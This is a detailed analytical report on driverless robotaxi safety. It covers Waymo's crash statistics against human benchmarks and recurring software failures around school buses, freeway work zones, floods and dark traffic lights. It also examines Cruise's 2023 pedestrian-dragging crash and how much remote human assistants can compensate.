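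Professional drivers are harder to assess. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise crashed considerably more often. The comparison covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and about three quarters of a million for Cruise. The dispute resumed in July 2026, when a report claimed that robotaxis in New York would cause more deaths and serious injuries than the for-hire cars they replaced. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Comparing a fleet in one city with drivers in another is risky because crash rates differ between cities. In Waymo's own benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

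#### Easier roads

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The human benchmark covers roughly the same streets, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but the result applies only to those streets. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there. Waymo also can't correct for the time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers if its cars do more of their driving late at night than the average driver does, and overstates it if they do less.

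Empty cars can explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven with no passenger to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

#### Company authorship

Waymo chose the method, wrote the main papers and supplies the mileage. The Swiss Re work is only partly independent. Three of the six people who wrote its first paper, which covered 3.8 million miles, also co-wrote Waymo's own crash studies.

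The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This distinction mattered because operators also had to report trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers judged only 22% of the 736 crashes that occurred on public roads with the automation switched on, across all companies, to be reportable to the police.

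Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Allowing only for counting error, the true reduction is probably between 59% and 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This supports the view that other drivers cause most of the front-to-rear crashes.

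In the IIHS figures for individual cities, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistent reporting. If drivers there seldom report minor crashes, the human rate will look too low. The reasonable-person test also involves judgement, and the study relies on Waymo's mileage data. Even so, the study makes it very hard to dismiss the safety advantage as a product of the company's own analysis.

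#### Old software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. If a new version were worse, the older miles would hide it for a while. Waymo answers that recent driving dominates the total, and 100 million of those miles date from the first half of 2026. It also says it evaluates each version before release.

Crash statistics can reveal some declines in safety fairly quickly. At its average rate, the fleet should have about 34 injury crashes in a three-month period in which it drives 50 million miles. If a new software version raised that number by half, the extra 17 crashes would probably be noticeable. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal a decline that quickly. Even if a new version doubled their rate, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of having none in those three months.

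A new city raises the same problem. Waymo lists "100%" fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none in any of them. The rule of three shows how different these three results are:

| City | Million miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

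Waymo's results pass the test easily in Los Angeles but only narrowly in Austin. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where average drivers would be expected to have about two over the same distance, but those drivers would also have none about 15% of the time by chance. The data cover five of the 14 metropolitan areas Waymo served in September, and there is no published comparison for the other nine.

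Safety evidence from one company is even less applicable to another, as Cruise's record in San Francisco shows. In July 2026 IIHS wrote that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, which made it impossible to calculate a crash rate for any other company. Even if all of Tesla's 10 million autonomous miles were driverless and free of serious crashes, the statistical upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, which is above Waymo's overall benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers.

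### A good average can hide a repeated failure

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still repeatedly mishandle one kind of situation. Suppose a difficult situation occurs once every 100,000 miles. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would encounter it about 2,700 times. If the cars mishandle it one time in ten, they make 270 mistakes. If one mistake in 50 injures somebody, that adds five injury crashes, which would lower Waymo's reduction in such crashes from 82.2% to 81.7%. Hardly anyone would notice that change, but 270 similar mistakes, some of them on video, would make the cars seem unable to drive.

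Crash data leave out many dangerous failures, such as when a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

If 270 robotaxis make the same mistake, they will keep making it until engineers change something, because they all run the same software, whereas most of 270 human drivers who made it would never repeat it. The shared software also weakens the statistics, because the rule of three assumes independent events. A faulty update could affect hundreds of cars on the same day, and no number of miles driven without incident before the update would have revealed the risk.

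Koopman expects people to keep comparing robotaxis with human drivers "on an incident-by-incident basis" because society will demand it, even if another policy would do less harm. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, objects that this comparison ignores how often each kind of event happens. A robotaxi sometimes does something dangerous that no human driver would do, but it also avoids many dangerous things that people do every day, and on a wide range of measures it endangers people 80% to 90% less often.

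The reply is right about the total amount of harm. A city that replaced average drivers with Waymos on the same streets should expect far fewer injuries. But the total doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. If the software handles school buses badly, children getting off them could be in more danger than before, even as the roads become safer for nearly everyone else.

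## Which situations still defeat driverless cars on the road?

Since autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars have driven past many school buses that had stopped for children, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. The cars have also entered closed freeway lanes and driven into flood water. The best evidence comes from recall filings, which companies write and NHTSA publishes. Waymo describes its conduct favourably in its filings, but it includes dates, counts and causes that it leaves out of its press statements.

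### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver switches off the lights and pulls in the arm.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 over a single case in Atlanta. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it, turned left around it and drove away, passing close to children who were getting off. The bus had its lights on and its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway and that the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

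Austin had more cases. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the school district filmed 19 violations between August 19, 2025, the first day of school, and November 14. That is about three every two weeks. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story.

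Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", including city buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. This failure differed from the one Waymo described in Atlanta because the car had recognised the bus and had stopped or was stopping for it.

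The first known case was on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. No car had hit anyone by December 10, when Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars.

The fix came quickly, but it probably removed only one of several causes. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, all from between September 25 and November 14, while Austin alone counted 19 violations. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore seem to have had another cause, unless Waymo's count missed some citations.

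The district soon complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology, and said that at least five of the 19 violations came after the update. Those five don't clearly show that the update failed, because the cars may not have had it yet. Waymo was installing it gradually from November 5. The news story on the federal letter places the five violations after November 17, but the district's videos end on November 14.

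Later incidents are harder to explain away. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). By then, every car in the fleet had been running the fix for eight weeks.

By then the district had tried to help. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the district's school buses in December, apparently to improve how its cars recognised and responded to the buses' signals. If the cars had been trained on too few examples, collecting more was the obvious remedy, though a month may have been too short for the new data to reach them. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. Pickford, who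 spoke for the district, said that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the query document, reports that the agency found "a large number" of school bus incidents, most of them after November 17, 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

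Most of the incidents happened after the update, so it did not solve the problem, but it may still have reduced how often they occurred. About 13 weeks of the school year came before November 17, and about 27 came between then and the end of May. If the incidents had split evenly between those two periods, the weekly rate would have halved, even as the fleet grew.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That would be encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every car that illegally passes a school bus is cited. Waymo's first known case, on September 22, 2025, did not lead to a citation.

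The failure rate per bus would settle the argument. NHTSA may well have it, because it sent Waymo a letter asking how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. Suppose that 200 Waymos in Austin each met one stopped bus on each of 60 school days. Nineteen failures in those 12,000 encounters would be about one in 630, or 99.8% reliability, which a school district would still find unacceptable. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's claim that the updated software does better than people. Outsiders can't check that claim without the number of encounters.

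### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin by November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Closed lanes interrupted the service midway through and ended it after a year.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars that entered a closure | What followed |
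|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Review after the next group of entries |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| May 18 | Bay Area | 7 | Freeway pause, then a recall and new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Not specified | 8 | Another software update |
| November 9 | Highway 101 near Burlingame, Bay Area | 3 | California's ban, national withdrawal, second recall |

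The counts of 13 incidents in June headlines and 11 in November headlines are both correct. They cover different months, so they add up to 24. The true total is probably higher, because Waymo mentioned "other events" in its June recall without listing them.

Those are counts of cars, and 15 of the 24 entries happened on three days, when several cars with the same software made the same mistake.

Waymo attributed the spring failures to more than one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started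 freaking out" as it approached merging lanes.

Waymo's remedy addressed each of these. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down whenever the car might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and arranged for more remote assistance. It began updating cars on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. (Hubbard dates the end of the pause to late July, so the return was probably gradual.)

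The remedy did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated its software again on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three Waymo cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones.

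It is unclear whether the June software helped. The spring list has 13 entries in 38 days and the autumn list has 11 in 40. Waymo had a larger fleet by autumn, and restrictions kept its cars off some freeways for part of the spring. Without the freeway miles driven in each period, nobody can turn these counts into rates. Any improvement was too small to satisfy the regulator.

A day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo met a traffic break, in which a police car moves across the lanes to slow or stop the traffic behind it. The Waymo tried to overtake, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked its way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the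 incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective action. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. By November 17 Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide.

Waymo filed a new recall on November 19 covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. For now, it is keeping them off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

Waymo has called the freeway incidents "largely isolated" and stresses that nobody was hurt. It also said the autumn incidents involved no collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

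The entries may well be rare per mile, but "isolated" is a poor word for a mistake that seven cars made on the same day and that came back after two updates. The lack of injuries is some evidence that the risk is low, but not strong evidence. By the rule of three, 24 entries without an injury are compatible with an injury risk as high as one in eight per entry, and the true limit is higher because the entries came in groups. People on foot in a closed lane have little protection from a car travelling at speed.

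Human drivers also kill people in work zones, but Waymo's good crash record excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether the company's cars are safer than human drivers in freeway work zones.

### Floods, hand signals and dark traffic lights

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to floodwater too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mph speed limit. The software detected the water and flagged it as possibly impassable, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

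This case suggests that a safe car must both recognize a situation it can't handle and respond correctly. The software flagged the danger but lacked the right response, which was to stop. On a faster road, stopping is also risky because the driver behind may not expect it, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would cause crashes. The software has to judge whether the water is deep enough to justify that risk.

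Waymo changed its operations the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. The recall that followed covered 3,791 cars. NHTSA acknowledged the recall and reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

The second recall of November 19 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A person told to wait would remember the instruction during the few seconds the officer was out of sight, but the software apparently did not retain it reliably. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, which is too recent to show whether the repair worked.

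Emergency vehicles have been a problem for longer. San Francisco's fire department was already complaining in 2023 that robotaxis got in its way, and that August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine answering a call. In March 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that a self-driving car had blocked an ambulance in Austin. Federal regulators raised the issue that July. The June freeway remedy also included a better response to emergency vehicles near roadworks, but the attempt to pass the police in November shows that the cars could still get this wrong.

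Hundreds of dark traffic lights at once can also stop a robotaxi fleet, even if the software handles nearly all of them correctly. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped at junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended its service. California requires drivers to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its cars were designed to do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some of the cars asked remote staff for confirmation first, and the requests piled up.

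### Cruise's pedestrian crash

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco was much stranger than any of these. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

Stopping was correct, but the software then classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of where the woman was. The car tried to pull over to the kerb, which is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road, and dragged her about 20 feet.

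Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million driverless miles at the time, so the crash came sooner than that rate would suggest. At the same rate, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year, as Waymo's does, would average between two and 20 such events a year.

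California had already suspended Cruise's permits by the time the company made the repair. Cruise never returned to driverless service, so it is unknown whether the repair would have worked. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports to federal regulators.

### How much other companies disclose

Waymo appears most often on this list partly because it drives by far the most in the United States and partly because outsiders know more about its failures.

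The school-bus cases involved no crash that Waymo had to report, so they became known through video. After opening an investigation, NHTSA wrote to Waymo demanding footage of every incident and an explanation of how the software made each decision and what remote staff did. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not cooperate. Only some of the answers are public; the total in the school-bus query, for example, is confidential.

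Tesla has disclosed less. In 2025 it had NHTSA withhold the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not how. According to BGR, a federal investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology began with 58 incident reports. That investigation concerns customers' cars with a human supervising, so the 58 reports can't be meaningfully compared with Waymo's 24 freeway entries.

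Zoox has filed recalls much like Waymo's. In December 2025 it recalled 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions or blocked crosswalks. It had found 62 cases in a little over three months, which is a lot for such a small fleet.

In China the evidence comes mainly from news reports and passengers' videos. In August 2025 an Apollo Go robotaxi in Chongqing fell into a construction pit with a passenger on board, who escaped without serious injury. The failure looks similar to Waymo's problem with work zones. China has no equivalent of NHTSA's public recall filings to show whether the car failed to see the barriers or misunderstood them, or how often something similar had happened before. When a company discloses little, a short list of known failures is almost no evidence of how well its cars drive.

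### Are these edge cases?

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* says Waymo's expansion is "exposing edge cases faster than the software can handle them", then adds that highway construction zones are not rare. The two statements are compatible under Koopman's definition because an everyday event can still be scarce in the training data.

Freeway closures fit that definition fairly well. They happen all the time in any large city, but Waymo had offered freeway rides for only six months when the seven cars drove between the cones. Its long experience on city streets would have included plenty of roadworks, but at lower speeds and with different layouts.

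Rarity doesn't easily explain Waymo's failures around school buses, which stop on ordinary streets twice a day. The company had passed 100 million driverless miles before the failures in Austin began. In the fault behind the first recall, the cars recognised the bus and responded to it. Waymo traced that fault to one software release, which broke something that had worked before. The flood and work-zone recalls, by contrast, cover software going back to March 2022, so those cars had probably never been able to handle floods or work zones.

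Of these situations, most people would call only Cruise's crash a freak event. Any taxi driver would expect to meet the others, even if they are edge cases.

It is more informative to sort the failures by what went wrong.

| Situation | Did the car perceive it? | Did it interpret it correctly? | Did the repair work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, Atlanta | No, according to Waymo | No | Unclear |
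| School buses, the recalled fault | Yes | No, it treated itself as an obstruction | Most known incidents came later, perhaps from other causes |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | It did not recognise the signs | No | Closed-lane entries continued |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | Not always | No, it put other hazards first | No, despite two updates |
| Flooded road | Yes | Partly, it slowed but did not stop | Waymo avoids the conditions |
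| Police hand signals | Until something blocked its view | No | Too early to tell |
| Dark traffic lights | Yes | Mostly, but some cars asked for help | No comparable test known |
| Pedestrian under the car, Cruise | It lost track of her | No, it took the crash for a side impact | Never tested in driverless service |

Few of these failures were purely perceptual. More often the software had most of the relevant information but applied a rule that is right in other circumstances. A car should usually get out of a bus's way, avoid hazards on a freeway, slow down for water and pull over after a collision, but in these cases something else should have overridden the rule.

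A car that already recognises a stopped school bus may not benefit from another thousand pictures of one. It needs to learn which consideration takes priority when two conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Engineers can fix one conflict, as Waymo did in November 2025, and the car may still make the same visible mistake for other reasons.

Waymo's most dependable fix has been to stop driving where the failure occurs. It did this for flood-prone roads in April and for freeways in May and again in November. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, regardless of its software. But this limits where the cars can operate and doesn't make them any better at handling the situation.

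The Austin school district had asked Waymo for the same kind of fix, a pause in service while children travel to and from school. Waymo stopped using freeways but refused to pause during school travel hours. School buses can stop on almost any residential street, so avoiding them would have meant suspending much of the Austin service twice a day.

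## How much do remote human staff make up for what the software cannot handle?

Remote staff can help when the software flags low confidence, which may happen several times an hour. They can do little when it makes a mistake without flagging it, and a few dozen people cannot quickly help hundreds of cars at once. No company says how often its staff currently step in, so outsiders must estimate it from staffing levels and older figures.

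### From the request to the answer

Much of what outsiders know about the use of remote staff comes from letters that seven companies sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating the practice. The first, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), is from a company that runs driverless trucks, and the others cover robotaxis and similar services.

Waymo's letter gives the fullest account. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation where more context might help, even if it could confidently continue alone. Waymo's system then finds an available assistant certified for that type of request. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. Others concern an obstacle the car may need to drive around.

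The remote assistant looks at live data from the car's sensors. Zoox's staff can also hear the car's surroundings and see what the software plans to do next. Motional, a robotaxi developer that bases this work in Las Vegas, gives its staff data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. The assistant then answers the software's question or suggests a path, and the software checks the suggestion against current conditions before acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

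Waymo says remote staff take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's question, and that in the vast majority of cases the car has resolved the question before the answer arrives. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly while they wait. The companies say that if the connection fails, the car will find a safe place to stop without help.

### Answering, proposing and steering

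Remote staff may answer a question, propose a path, or steer the car themselves. All seven companies allow some form of advice, but only Tesla told Markey that its staff may steer.

| Company | What staff may do | Can they move the car directly? | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Only by prompting a 2-mph creep off a fast road, unused outside training as of February 2026 | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
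| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No | 333 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | No | Not given |

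*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the investigation report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats signal delays as a serious safety concern, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 feet in that time. But the delay matters much less when the car is stationary or the software is still avoiding collisions, and it is far shorter than the seconds a person needs to respond. Signal delay matters most for Tesla, which did not disclose its figure.

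Tesla says its remote staff take control only after trying everything else, and only once the car has stopped. This lets them move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five crashes in federal filings that happened with a remote operator in control. The filings leave out successful takeovers, so they don't show whether those five crashes came from 20 takeovers, which would be alarming, or from 20,000, which might be acceptable.

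### How often do the cars need help?

Cruise is the only company here with a published rate of remote assistance, and the figure dates from 2023. After the company grounded its fleet that autumn, Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reported that remote staff had been helping a given car 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise typically had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said reducing the help much further would have little cost benefit.

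The number of people a fleet needs depends on how often its cars ask and how long each request takes:

staff busy per 100 cars = 100 × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If Cruise's cars averaged 12 mph (an assumption), one session every 4.5 miles would be about 2.7 an hour. Spending 3% of the time in sessions would then mean about 40 seconds for each:

100 × 2.7 × 0.67 ÷ 60 ≈ 3 people

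Cruise had five to seven people per 100 cars, roughly twice as many. It needed some slack because requests arrive at random, and several cars will sometimes ask in the same few seconds. The standard formula for call-centre queues shows how much difference the slack makes:

| Cars on the road | Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 51% | 20 seconds |
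| 100 | 6 | 10% | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 36 | about 20% | 1.4 seconds |

A large fleet needs fewer remote staff per car because when one group of cars happens to need more help than usual, another tends to need less. A fleet ten times as large needs only six times as many staff to keep the average wait almost the same.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, less than half of Cruise's staffing per car, but this overstates the difference because many of Waymo's cars are parked or charging at any given moment. The fleet was driving four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would have been on the road at a time, or 23 for every assistant.

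If those 1,600 cars needed help as often as Cruise's did, they would keep about 48 people busy, and Waymo had 70. So Waymo's staffing doesn't show that its cars needed less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023. They may well have needed less, since Waymo says better software has "materially reduced" its requests per mile, and some of the 70 handle crashes and towing instead of routine questions.

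The staffing limits how much human attention the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, or about 11 seconds per mile. The cars actually get less than that, since staff spend some of their time waiting for requests. This is too little time for people to drive the cars remotely, so the software must be doing nearly all the driving.

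But 11 seconds a mile is also enough for a 30-second answer every three miles. Markey asked how often Waymo's and other companies' cars need help, but all seven companies refused to give their rates. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not "material" because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a good reason to also publish the number of requests that people answer. In March Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

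Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 only about 6% did, because the software had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares of all remote sessions, so they don't show whether the cars need help less often overall.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman sees nothing wrong with remote assistance if companies do it safely, and doubts that robotaxis are viable for general use without it. He argues that its safety depends on four conditions: the car requests help when it needs it, the remote worker understands the scene, the worker has the time and authority to resolve the problem, and the company keeps dangerous human mistakes rare.

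The first condition, that the car recognizes when it needs help, is the hardest to meet because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If the software mistakes a coned-off freeway lane for an open one, the error won't trigger a request for help, and nobody at Waymo watches the cars continuously. Engineers could make the cars request help more readily, but each extra request takes staff time.

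A remote assistant may need more than a live view to understand the scene. Koopman's examples include whether a pedestrian on the ground was hit or tripped, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant may have to replay the previous minute to find out. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the essential fact was that a woman was under the car.

Koopman thinks a person could need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. A car at 65 mph travels about 950 feet in ten seconds, so the software has to handle anything urgent itself. Waymo also says its requests for remote help aren't designed for avoiding collisions. Even with plenty of time, staff may lack the authority or the means to help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told a San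 Francisco hearing in March 2026 that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled Waymo and emergency crews have to do it. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, but this also gives them more chances to cause a crash.

Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice given mistakenly by a remote assistant. That is plausible when the assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. Koopman's counterexample is a car that requests help because its software cannot determine whether a traffic light is red. That car has no independent way to check the assistant's answer.

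A Waymo in Austin similarly relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant before it passed a school bus on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the software fix, according to the federal investigation that Markey's office cites. At least one failure since the fix was therefore partly a human mistake. The office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine licence. Waymo says it trains them in US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States.

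Koopman goes further, writing that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. This is almost true by definition, because any mistake the software makes alone can count as a failure to request help. The conditions are more useful for working out what to repair. For example, a better video feed would not have helped a car that never requested help, and more training data for the car would not have corrected the remote assistant's answer in Austin.

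### Is the car still in charge?

Koopman calls today's services a hybrid of computer and human driver, in which remote staff are essential to safety. The companies insist that the software is the only driver. Waymo says in its letter that assistants give advice the car may use or reject, and that the car remains in control while it waits.

Waymo's cars appear less independent in the company's January 2026 filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) explained that cars unsure about a dark traffic light "wait until their requests are addressed" by remote staff. If a car will not cross until a person answers, that answer is effectively permission, even if the software then does all the steering.

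The companies are right about who controls the steering and brakes, and Koopman is right that the service depends on people. Without remote staff, the cars should still be able to stop without hitting anything, but some would stay where they stopped. Brad Templeton (2023), in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, argues that asking for help a few times an hour is not a safety matter. That holds if a stopped car is only a nuisance, as it is on a quiet street, but a car stopped in front of a fire station could delay a fire crew and lead to someone's death.

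### When hundreds of cars ask at once

The queueing calculation assumed that requests for help from different cars are independent of one another. That assumption fails during a power cut because every car in the area meets dark traffic lights at the same time.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025, at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Suppose 400 of them are on the road at once, and each drives for six minutes between traffic lights that are out and asks for confirmation at every one. Suppose also that each answer takes a minute and that 35 of the 70 assistants are free.

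With no waiting, each car would need help once every seven minutes, and the fleet would need 400 ÷ 7, or 57 assistants. The 35 who are free can help only 35 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 400 ÷ 35, or 11.4 minutes. It spends six of those minutes driving, 4.4 waiting in the queue and one getting an answer. About 190 of the 400 cars are stopped at any time, many of them at junctions.

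If the cars requested help at only one dark traffic light in ten, fewer than seven assistants would be enough, and hardly any car would wait. The service can therefore appear to work well until requests outnumber the free assistants, and then deteriorate quickly.

Waymo's account of the evening fits this pattern. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and by 5:55 p.m. Waymo had suspended the service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. KQED and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is a count of stops, some of which had ordinary causes such as traffic. The example is harsher than the real evening because it would produce about 2,100 long stops in a single hour.

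More than 96% of the real stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but the others still caused harm. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A city emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline waited on hold for 53 minutes.

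Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the queue, although the cars created it by requesting confirmation about lights that, by Waymo's account, they could usually handle. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller.

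Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer of them. In the example, reducing requests tenfold helps more than doubling the staff of 70 would. Waymo also says it can now bring in more people during an emergency, but at the March hearing it would not say how many it had hired. Zoox takes robotaxis out of service when its assistants are too busy.

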